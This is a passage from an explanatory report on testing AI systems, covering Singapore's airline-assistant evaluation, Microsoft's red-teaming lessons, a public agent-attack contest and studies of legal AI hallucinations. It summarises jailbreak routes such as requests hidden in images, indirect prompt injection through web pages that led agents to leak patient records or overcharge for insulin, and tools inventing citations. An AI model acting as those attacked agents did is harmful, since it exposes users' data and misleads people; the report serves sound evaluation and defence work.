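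Two 2026 papers provide some support for Resaro's design. *Can We Trust the Judges?* planted factual errors in answers and found that methods which split an answer into claims tracked the errors better than asking an LLM to score the whole answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, three judges all found errors better when they could see the source text, though their F1 scores only rose from around 0.2 to between 0.34 and 0.48, which is still low. Resaro's judge compared claims with a reference answer, so it didn't have to rely on its own knowledge of the airline's policies.

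Resaro's judge checked claims, so its sensitivity and specificity would have to be measured on claims too. Resaro publishes neither figure. IMDA says the airline test included review by subject experts, but Resaro's account doesn't describe that review, so it's unclear whether anyone compared the judge's verdicts with human labels.

### What 2,800 questions can support

The 3/n rule would give an upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate if 2,800 independent and representative questions had all passed, but SIA's questions don't justify that figure.

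Altered versions of one question tend to pass or fail together. A standard formula in survey statistics estimates how many independent questions a set is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number of versions of each original, and ρ is the correlation between the results for versions of the same original. Resaro's set has about 930 altered questions. If each original had five versions and ρ were 0.5, the 930 would give about as much information as 310 independent questions. If ρ were 1, they would give as much as 186, one for each original. Resaro doesn't give the number of originals. The LLM-written questions may have the same problem, since several could come from one document.

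Altered versions of the same question may produce similar results, and testers can allow for this when they calculate a margin of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared pairs of comments on scientific papers. Because pairs from the same paper resemble each other, the study repeatedly resampled whole papers rather than single pairs to see how much the result varied. An airline could resample its original questions in the same way, keeping each one together with all its altered versions.

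Resaro lists repeated runs as future work, so it appears to have asked each question only once. This matters less for the average score than it might seem, since repeats add no new questions. But single runs can't show which questions get different answers from one day to the next, as the housing voucher question did in New York. They also weaken the robustness test, because when the assistant answers a question correctly but fails the misspelled version, the cause may be the misspelling, or the assistant may have failed the original too on a second try.

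Resaro also acknowledges that it gave every claim the same weight. In the flight example, leaving out the 24-hour deadline lowers the assistant's score as much as leaving out that customers can make the change online, though only the deadline could make someone lose a ticket. If the deadline had a weight of 5 and the other claims a weight of 1, recall would fall from 0.67 to 0.40. The AI Verify Foundation's report gives the medical example of a colonoscopy summary that omits the number of polyps, an omission that no score for the rest of the summary can make up for.

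### Setting the pass mark

Resaro leaves it to each company to decide what score is good enough, and doesn't say what SIA decided. The Starter Kit that IMDA published in January 2026 tells organisations to set their thresholds before testing, so that they can't simply move them once they see the results. They may change a threshold afterwards only with evidence and a written record.

Some failures call for what IMDA calls a hard gate, a limit the system must meet whatever its average score. For illegal content or advice on self-harm, the threshold on a benchmark is zero failures. For other failures, an organisation can compare the system with a baseline such as the staff who used to do the job, a competing product, the previous version or the underlying model. If no suitable baseline exists, IMDA allows a threshold based on a quick trial of the system itself. This is the weakest option because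 the system will probably pass a threshold based on what it already does.

IMDA's example is Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. It has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing replies, and its default pass mark is 95% safe responses. A chatbot could respond unsafely to 80 prompts and still pass, but any failure on a high-stakes topic, such as harmful specialist advice, requires an investigation even if the chatbot passes overall. An airline could apply the same rule to questions about visas, passport validity and medical clearance.

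The pass mark should also allow for chance. A system that gets 15 of 300 questions wrong has a measured error rate of 5%, but the 95% upper limit on its true rate is between 7% and 8%. A company that can't tolerate more than 5% needs either a better result or a larger test.

### Singapore's pilot and the unpublished results

The airline test was separate from the larger Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation ran from February to May 2025. The pilot paired organisations behind 17 AI applications with 16 testing firms. Twelve of the applications were for internal users, such as bank staff, and five were for the public. Of the 17, twelve had a human in the loop.

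According to the AI Verify Foundation, inaccuracy was the most common risk, identified for 15 of the 17 applications. The next most common were breaches of rules specific to the use and unsafe content, each identified for nine applications. Testers simulated unusual situations for ten applications, wrote product-specific questions for nine, used red teaming on seven and ran standard benchmarks on five. LLM judges and human reviewers each helped mark the results for 13 or 14 applications (the report's text and table give different figures).

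Most tests used only a few hundred cases. For example, Resaro tested an anti-money-laundering assistant for the software firm Tookitaki on 400 cases, 100 of which contained deliberate errors such as missing values. Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding suitable test data, so SIA's reliance on synthetic questions was not unusual.

In Unique's *AI Verify Foundation*, a software firm says the pilot's tests of its investment research assistant showed where poor retrieval led to poor answers, and helped the firm improve the search and the prompts.

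IMDA and AI Verify Foundation "sought no access to the actual results" of the pilot, and the same is true of its successor, which began in July 2025. According to their *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), results stay confidential between the tester and the organisation whose product it tests, and participants publish a case study that leaves them out. By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Its published material shows how companies test their products, but not how many of the products did well.

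Secrecy is reasonable because few companies would volunteer for testing if bad results became public, and scores from different question sets aren't comparable. But without the results, a Singapore Airlines customer can conclude only that the airline paid attention to accuracy before and during an outside test, and that the method could find many ordinary faults. She can't tell whether the assistant is accurate, whether it met any particular standard, or whether the airline fixed whatever Resaro found. For that, the airline would have to publish the scores with the pass mark, the judge's error rates and the number of original questions.

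Singapore plans to accredit firms that test AI systems. The Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026 as the launch date and said there is no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm. Resaro is among the firms that have shown interest. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming, which should make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. The scheme and the standard should both help companies that buy tests, but they will help the public less if the results stay private.

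### Testing again after release

Airlines often change their fares, baggage rules and routes, so a test from before launch soon goes out of date. IMDA counts a new model, new instructions or a new feature as a significant change that calls for repeating the same tests. If users bring up topics that the test didn't cover, the testers should add them.

The reference answers need updating too. If the airline shortens a deadline from 48 hours to 24 and nobody edits the reference, the test will fail the correct answer and pass the old one. The judge may also need recalibrating when the assistant changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns against assuming that a judge's error rates are the same for different models, so error rates measured on the old version of an assistant may not apply to the new one.

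Even if the airline changes nothing, its customers may start asking different questions, perhaps because a country has introduced a new visa. To detect this form of data drift, Resaro suggests collecting real questions that differ as much as possible from those in the original test, writing reference answers for them, and checking how the assistant does. This is a good way to find new weaknesses, but estimating the assistant's overall error rate still requires a random sample of recent questions.

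## Microsoft's red team and the deliberate search for failures

Resaro left adversarial questions out of its test for Singapore Airlines. Microsoft has had a team searching for weaknesses in its AI systems since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 of the team's operations, which covered over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024.

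Some of the products were models that customers reach over the internet, and others were complete systems, such as copilots (assistants built into other software) and plugins. In 2021 the team concentrated on security, for example whether an outsider could steal data. As products built on LLMs spread, it spent more of its time on safety, which at Microsoft means harmful or illegal content. The authors work for Microsoft and don't say how many failures the team found or how many the company fixed, so their paper is much more useful as a guide to method than as evidence about Microsoft's products.

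### One finding, from threat model to repair

The team describes each finding in a standard form that shows who could cause the failure, how, and what harm would follow. The right-hand column below gives an example from one of the paper's case studies, an AI application that processes videos.

| Part of the record | What it covers | The video application |
|---|---|---|
| System | The product under test | An AI application that accepts videos from users |
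| Actor | The person the team imitates, who may be an attacker or an ordinary user | An attacker who can upload a file |
| Technique | The methods, with the steps needed to repeat them | Scan the services behind the application, then upload a specially made file |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the failure possible | An outdated component that an outsider could trick into contacting internal resources |
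| Impact | The harm that could follow | Access to internal resources, and more privileges than the attacker should have |

The component was FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. The old version had a known type of flaw, server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. This is dangerous because the server can often reach systems that the outsider can't. The team uploaded its file and checked the application's replies for details of internal resources.

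The developers updated FFmpeg to a secure version and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. The isolation should still help if somebody later finds a flaw in the new version. The language model had nothing to do with this failure, so testing the model alone would have missed it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report a re-test. In a thorough one, the team would upload the original file and some variations, then check the server's own records for internal requests, since the server could make such requests and still return a harmless-looking reply. The team could also run the old FFmpeg inside the isolated environment on a test copy, to see whether isolation is enough by itself. It would also process some ordinary videos to make sure the product still worked.

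### Lessons for other businesses

Microsoft's red team starts with the harm a system could cause and works back to the ways it could happen. The same model might help a novelist with a plot or summarise patients' records, and an error in a patient's summary is far more dangerous. A business that begins with a list of famous attacks may spend its time on failures that would hardly matter to its customers.

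The team also found that simple methods often work as well as sophisticated ones. One model usually refused to help with illegal activity when a tester typed the request, but often complied when the request was inside an image. In another operation, the team combined several weaknesses in the model and the software around it to extract users' private data. Testers who checked each part separately could easily have missed the combination.

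Some of the operations involved no attack. Testers posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. In a test of an image generator, they asked for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying gender, ran each request 50 times and labelled the results by hand. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose. This matters to most businesses because most of their users aren't attackers.

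### Planning an exercise

Suppose an online furniture shop has a chatbot that can look up orders and issue refunds of up to $200. A red-team exercise should start with a written scope that lists the harms the shop cares about, such as refunding the wrong person, revealing a customer's address or giving dangerous advice on fixing a wardrobe to a wall. The test questions have to match that scope. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), who all work for the IT services company Infosys, warn that a success rate can mislead if a team tests a banking chatbot with questions unrelated to banking.

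The scope should also include long conversations, because a customer who gets a refusal will often ask again in another way, and the shop needs to know what happens after several tries. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or use red-teaming datasets, and 19 of them had worked only on single exchanges. Only three came from industry, so company teams may do better.

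Next, the shop decides how much access to give the testers. If they can use only the public chat window, they learn what an outsider could do. If they can also read the chatbot's instructions and logs, they will probably find more in the same time and explain the causes better. Either way, they should work on a copy with invented customers and fake money. The shop should record the testers' access and hours, because two days of failed attempts from the chat window are much weaker evidence of safety than two months of failed attempts with full access.

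A red team needs people who know the business as well as security specialists. A refunds clerk knows which excuses customers use, and the team also needs someone who can tell whether the wardrobe advice is safe. Microsoft's team finds LLM judges adequate for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where it has relied on experts.

Automated tools are good for repetition and variety. Microsoft's free tool, PyRIT, writes variations on an attack, runs them and scores the replies. *HoF-Bench* (2026) measured how well automated analysers could rediscover known flaws in software. Together, the runs found most of the flaws, but no single run did. Spreading the same number of runs across different models found more, because the flaws each model missed only partly overlapped. A shop that has paid for ten automated runs may therefore do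 better to divide them among several models.

### Confirming, rating and repairing failures

Somebody has to check what the tools report. In *Agentic Security* (2026), an automated system reported many successful attacks on an AI service, but most were refusals that its scorer had flagged because they repeated the harmful phrase. According to the paper, scorers that match words catch about 90% of real successes and wrongly flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 50 of 1,000 attacks really succeed, such a scorer will flag 45 of them along with 285 harmless replies, so only about 14% of its reported successes will be real.

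The team then rates each confirmed failure by how much harm it could do and how easily it happens. If the furniture chatbot gives a customer's address to anyone who asks, the shop should probably take it offline that day, but a rude poem that takes 40 attempts to produce can wait. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes reporting the spread of severity alongside the share of failures that testers can reproduce, and having experts check a sample for false alarms. These figures are more useful than a total that counts every failure equally.

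At Microsoft, the red team finds the problems and the product teams repair them. Each failure therefore needs an owner and a deadline, or it may go unrepaired. Repairs can also cause new faults. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend "break-fix cycles", in which testers attack the repaired product again and developers fix what the testers find. Microsoft used such cycles on its Phi-3 language models.

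The confirmed failures should go into a regression test, a permanent set of checks that the shop repeats after every change. The old version of FFmpeg would probably fail the same way every time, but an attack on a chatbot may fail on one run and succeed on the next. If an attack worked one time in five, it would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, even if nobody had repaired the chatbot. It takes 14 failed attacks in a row to bring that chance below 5%, or 59 if the attack worked one time in twenty.

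The set also needs new variations, so that developers can't pass it by fixing only the known examples. It needs legitimate requests too, because a chatbot that refuses every refund would pass all the security checks.

### When to stop looking

A red team could keep testing forever, so it needs a rule for stopping. The simplest is to stop when the budget runs out, but then the shop has no idea how much is left to find. The team can also stop when new kinds of failure become rare.

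A method called Good–Turing estimation, which *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies to machine-learning systems in use, gives a rough measure of this:

chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of sessions

Suppose the testers have run 400 sessions and found 25 kinds of failure, 12 of which appeared only once. The estimate is 12/400, or 3%. If nearly every kind had appeared several times, the team would have more reason to think it had found most of the failures its methods could find. The formula assumes that the next session will resemble the earlier ones, so a new tester with different ideas could make the estimate useless.

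A team that recalculates after every session and stops as soon as the figure looks good will tend to stop on a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers an upper limit that stays valid however often the team checks it. The paper also groups failures by the repair they need, which is sensible for a business because ten wordings of the same trick then count as one kind of failure.

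### Estimating what two teams missed

With two teams, the shop can also estimate the total number of failures. Suppose they search the same chatbot separately, one finding 20 failures and the other 15, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the failures, its 15 are 30% of the total, and the total is 50:

total ≈ 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different failures, which leaves about 21 that neither found.

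Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked. Software engineers borrowed it for code inspection. Two people read the same program for defects, and the estimate helps them decide whether somebody should read it again. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a review that found inspections catch only 57% of defects on average.

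The result depends heavily on the overlap. If the two teams had one fewer failure in common, the estimate would be 60, and with one more it would be 43. If they had none in common, the formula would divide by zero. El-Emam and Laitenberger compared six estimators in simulated inspections and preferred a version by Chapman, which avoids this:

total ≈ (20 + 1) × (15 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 = 47

The method assumes that every failure is equally easy to find, which is hardly ever true. Suppose the chatbot has 100 failures, and each team has a 50% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 80 hard ones. On average, each team will find 18 failures, including 5.8 that the other team also finds, most of them easy. The formula gives a total of 56. This is too low because the teams tend to find the same easy failures, which makes it look as though they have found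 most of what is there.

The estimate leaves out failures that neither team could have found. If both teams test only in English and only with single questions, it can't include a failure that appears in Spanish or on the fifth turn of a conversation. Choosing teams with different skills helps, but they shouldn't divide the product between them. If one team tests only refunds and the other only privacy, they will find almost none of the same failures, and the estimate will be far too high.

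Software studies mostly confirm that the estimates are too low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from inspections of real requirements documents and found that the estimates tended to be too low, and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, even Chapman's version was typically 57% to 93% too low when the two inspectors were least likely to find the same defects. *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, which also studied requirements documents, found that the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect again. The furniture shop should take 50 as a sign that a good deal remains to be found, but should not treat the remaining 21 as an exact count.

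### A public contest with 1.8 million attempts

A company can invite the public to look for failures instead of hiring teams to do it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan AI ran online from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsors that included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents (systems that can act through software tools) to break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

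The organisers wrote 44 scenarios and used 22 language models to run the agents. In one scenario, an agent helped a medical office with the records of 100 patients, and contestants had to make it reveal another patient's information. In another, they had to persuade a sales agent to charge at least $350 a vial for insulin when the legal limit was $35. The tools were simulated, and contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated judges marked the attempts, and contestants could appeal to human experts. Contestants had good reason to appeal if a successful attack was rejected but little reason to report a failed one that was accepted, so the count of successful attacks may be somewhat high.

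Contestants successfully attacked every model. Direct attacks, which the contestant typed into the chat, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material the agent reads while doing its job, such as a web page, succeeded in 27.1%. A company whose agent reads incoming email is therefore exposed to attack by anyone who can send it a message.

### Why the count is not a failure rate

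Of the 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, but like any red team's success rate, this does not measure how often the systems fail in ordinary use. The contestants saw at once whether an attempt had worked, so they could keep improving it. Some of the $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successes, which gave contestants a reason to reuse anything that worked, so the 62,000 successes may come from a much smaller number of weaknesses. The contest's own figure is 12.7% because it counts sessions, each of which could contain several attempts.

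The rate also depended on the attackers' experience. OpenAI's o3 model was added late, which may have raised its measured rate, according to the paper.

To estimate the risk in use, a company would also need to know how often people attack its agent. If one session in 10,000 is an attack and 12.7% of attacks succeed, there will be about 13 successful attacks per million sessions. The company would then have to add the agent's failures with ordinary customers, which the contest did not measure.

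But a low success rate per attempt is not reassuring if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding within 20 tries and a 97% chance within 100. Real attempts aren't independent, and some agents were much harder to break than others, but one success may be enough to expose all 100 patients.

The organisers later selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attack produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and with 10 to 100 attacks most models produced nearly all of them. High rates are not surprising, because these attacks had already worked, often on the same models, but it is more worrying that they also worked on two models that had not been in the contest. More capable models weren't consistently harder to break, so a company can't assume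 that buying a better model will solve the problem. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones need their own tests.

### What counts as a successful attack

The definition of failure matters in red teaming as much as in other tests. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The researchers then applied eight automated evaluators from these papers to the same set of responses from two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3.

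For one type of attack, a researcher also labelled the responses by hand. Two of the evaluators disagreed with her labels in opposite directions:

| Who or what judged the responses | Successful attacks on Llama-2 | Successful attacks on Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A company that used HarmBench might choose Llama-3 as the safer model, and one that used OpenAI Moderation might choose Llama-2. HarmBench missed many cases in which Llama-3 wrote misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the researcher did not count, and 32 of them appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The other six evaluators put the two models within a percentage point of each other. The researcher's labels are one person's judgement, so they are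 not a perfect standard.

Wan and colleagues distinguish between doing what an attacker asks and producing something that could cause harm. Suppose the furniture chatbot agrees to sell a sofa for $1, but the ordering system ignores it. The chatbot has complied, but the shop has lost no money, though the customer may argue about the price. The shop should rate this separately from a refund that is actually paid.

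### Does red teaming prove anything?

Critics complain that red teaming is inconsistent, that companies do it only occasionally, and that some do it for show. In the title of a 2024 paper, Feffer, Sinha, Lipton and Heidari ask whether red teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater".

There is good evidence for the first complaint. Wan and colleagues show how much the choice of evaluator matters. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a success rate applies to one session and may not be reproducible, so they suggest running the test several times to get a rough benchmark. Repeating the test would reduce random variation, but two companies' rates would still not be comparable if they used different attackers or definitions of success.

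Microsoft's team replies that red teaming and benchmarking are different jobs. A benchmark compares models on the same questions, while a red team looks for harms that nobody has yet written questions about. This is a good answer as long as companies don't advertise their red team's success rate as a safety score.

Most practitioners would probably agree with the critics that occasional red teaming is not enough. Srivastava and colleagues want companies to repeat the exercise, especially after a major change to the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that securing AI systems "will never be complete", and they want to make attacks cost more than the attacker could gain. For example, few thieves would spend a week of skilled work to get a $200 refund from the furniture chatbot.

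The argument about cost has two weaknesses. Once someone publishes a working attack, others can copy it at almost no cost, and many of the contest's attacks worked on several models. Making attacks more costly also doesn't protect a customer who gets dangerous advice after an innocent question, since she isn't attacking the chatbot.

The charge that red teaming is for show is harder to answer, because the company usually chooses the testers, the scope and what to publish. An organisation can also use the term loosely, as New York's technology office did for its weekly review of users' questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that the field has yet to work out how teams should standardise and communicate their findings. For now, a customer who hears that a company has red-teamed its product should ask what the team was looking for, how long it had, what it found and whether anyone repeated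 the attacks after the repairs. Good answers would show that particular failures were possible and that the repairs stopped them, but not that few failures remain.

### Watching the live system

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that companies should expect some attacks to succeed after launch and prepare to detect them. Ordinary software often shows obvious symptoms when it fails, but a chatbot that has followed an attacker's instructions may produce a reply that looks normal. They recommend recording the whole process, including which documents the system retrieved, where they came from, whether anyone had changed them and what each software tool returned. This is a position paper, so it doesn't show how many attacks such monitoring would catch.

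The furniture shop could compare every refund with its order records and investigate any that didn't match. This would catch a fraudulent refund even if the attacker had used a new trick. Wrong safety advice is harder to detect because there is no record to compare it with, so an expert would have to read a sample of conversations.

The shop may also need to keep personal data for longer than New York's 30 days for monitoring, because a customer may not discover a mistake until months later. It could keep full conversations briefly and records of refunds and suspected attacks for longer. When the shop finds an attack that worked, it can add the attack to the regression test and search the older records for other cases.

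## Legal research tools and automatic checks on answers

Most legal claims cite a judgment or statute that a checker can look up, so lawyers can check an AI system's answers against those sources. A shop can similarly check a refund against its order records without reading the conversation that led to it. Companies also sold legal AI tools as free of hallucination, and researchers then tested them.

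### The Stanford study

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. In late 2023 and early 2024, both launched research assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations to nearly zero, but neither company published evidence for these claims.

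Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly from Stanford University, tested three of these products in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They registered their 202 questions before running them, so they couldn't keep only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Seventy depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

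The researchers marked the responses by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

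The researchers also tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model, without giving it any documents to search. It gave incorrect information 43% of the time, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). Retrieval probably explains much of the difference, but the researchers had also told GPT-4 not to hedge, which may have raised its error rate.

LexisNexis's promise could be true in the narrow sense that its links opened real documents. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. The Westlaw tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held in *Robers v. United States*. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because the link opens a genuine judgment that a lawyer has to read to discover the problem.

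The results don't measure the error rate in a law office, since the researchers chose many of the questions to probe known weaknesses. The margin of error with 202 questions is about five or six percentage points either way. A fourth marker who worked only from the written criteria agreed with the original label on 85% of a sample of 48 responses, so some of the labels are debatable. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include a false statement.

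Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the researchers published their first results. LexisNexis released a new version of its product soon after the test. The figures therefore apply to these products as they were in spring 2024.

### Newer tests of legal tools

Vals' *VLAIR* (2025) gives much higher scores. In July 2025, Vals, a company that evaluates AI systems, asked ChatGPT and three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) 200 questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The specialised products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%.

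Vals also calculated an overall score, weighted 50% on accuracy, 40% on the quality of the sources and 10% on presentation. The AI products scored 74% to 78%, and a group of lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. That score may understate the lawyers' performance, because they tended to write shorter answers and lost marks for leaving out parts of the reference answer.

Vals let companies withdraw before publication, so these scores come only from companies willing to have them published. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major company took part but did not want its results made public. At least one participant is also a Vals customer. Neither LexisNexis nor Westlaw appears in the results, so the results can't show whether the products in the Stanford study have improved.

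Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested newer tools from both companies on a harder task. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state had a given rule on unemployment insurance. The reference answers came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling. In the table, precision is the share of a system's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of existing rules that it found.

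| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA, a research tool | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, and 596 times it reported a rule in a state that didn't have one. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the rules. For each rule, it listed states as having the rule, and the researchers counted any state missing from the list as a "no". A lawyer would probably read the list the same way.

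The comparison may favour STARA, which some of the researchers had helped to build. They tailored its search filters to the questions, but had to shorten the background they gave Westlaw's tool to fit a 300-character limit. They also found that the government's lawyers had missed some rules, including self-employment programmes or the laws authorising them in several states. Correcting for these omissions raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers didn't correct the commercial tools' scores, so STARA's uncorrected score of 83% is still the fair one to compare with theirs.

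The products in the Vals test also scored an average of 14 points lower on questions about more than one jurisdiction. A law firm that has seen a tool do well on questions about one state should test it again before using it to compare the laws of all fifty states.

### Invented citations in court

Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions worldwide that deal with false material from generative AI. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The database can't include false citations that nobody noticed, or those that a court noticed but did not write about.

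The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. But part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The database now has 1,390 cases from 2026, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, and 944 from earlier years. It held only about 712 cases at the end of 2025, so he has apparently added more than 200 older cases since then, and the counts for the latest quarters may also grow.

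Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, doubt that better models will solve the problem of false citations. They asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then looked up more than 8,000 citations. GPT-3.5 invented or mismatched about 25% of its citations. The best model from mid-2024, a version of GPT-4o, got 1.23% wrong, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% wrong. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and those cases were less well known and so harder to check.

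Both sides could be right, since the newest model Liu and colleagues tested came out before the number of cases began to fall. Their figures still show that a newer model can be worse at citations than an older one.

People who use specialised tools have also submitted unchecked claims. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Judges' offices can make the same mistake. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), an appeals court removed a Mississippi judge from a case in the same month after his order cited a nonexistent decision and quoted invented legislation. A law clerk had used AI to help draft the order.

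UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Software can help with both requirements, but each needs a different check.

### Does the cited source exist?

To check whether a source exists, a program picks out each citation, looks it up in a database and compares the case name with the name in the record. If the answer includes a quotation, the program searches the judgment for those words.

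The name matters because a false citation can use a real reference number. In an example from Liu and colleagues, "995 F.2d 348" appeared beside the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. That number belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so a program that looked up only the number would have accepted the citation.

Liu and colleagues tested how well AI systems find such errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from real court briefs written before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had decided. On the part reserved for testing, GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Opus 4.8, caught 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. A court clerk with little time might prefer Claude Code even though it misses more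 errors.

Nearly all the systems found most of the invented cases and mismatched names. Wrong page numbers were much harder to detect, and GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of them, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

A database can also be missing real cases. The test set contained 132 real citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of these. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it more often searched elsewhere before deciding. Commercial databases have fewer gaps, but a single search can cost up to $100. This cost is a particular problem for people without a lawyer, who were involved in 60% of the US cases LawDistrict analyzed.

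Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. If those proportions are about right, a program that checks only whether a case exists will miss nearly half the errors.

An automatic citation check will miss any false claim that has no citation. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software removed citations to overruled cases after the model had written its answer, which would leave the false claim in place and make it harder to check.

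### Does the source support the claim?

In the next check, an LLM judge or a person compares each claim with the passage cited for it, as in a faithfulness test.

In law, the checker also has to confirm that the source is still valid and applies to the question. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited source must be real and must also support the claim for the right jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case.

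Two errors from the Stanford study show how a matching passage can mislead. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that had overturned it. A judgment that overturns a rule will often describe the rule first, so a checker that reads only that description could wrongly treat the case as support. In the other error, Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognised players' rights to things they made in the online game Second Life, but the court had only been describing what the defendant, the company behind the game, had announced. To catch this error, a checker has to identify whose view the passage describes.

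GPT-5 caught 83.2% of the misrepresented cases in the test by Liu and colleagues. They warn that the result may not carry over to real filings, because many of the errors were artificial. Real misrepresentations may be subtler than planted ones.

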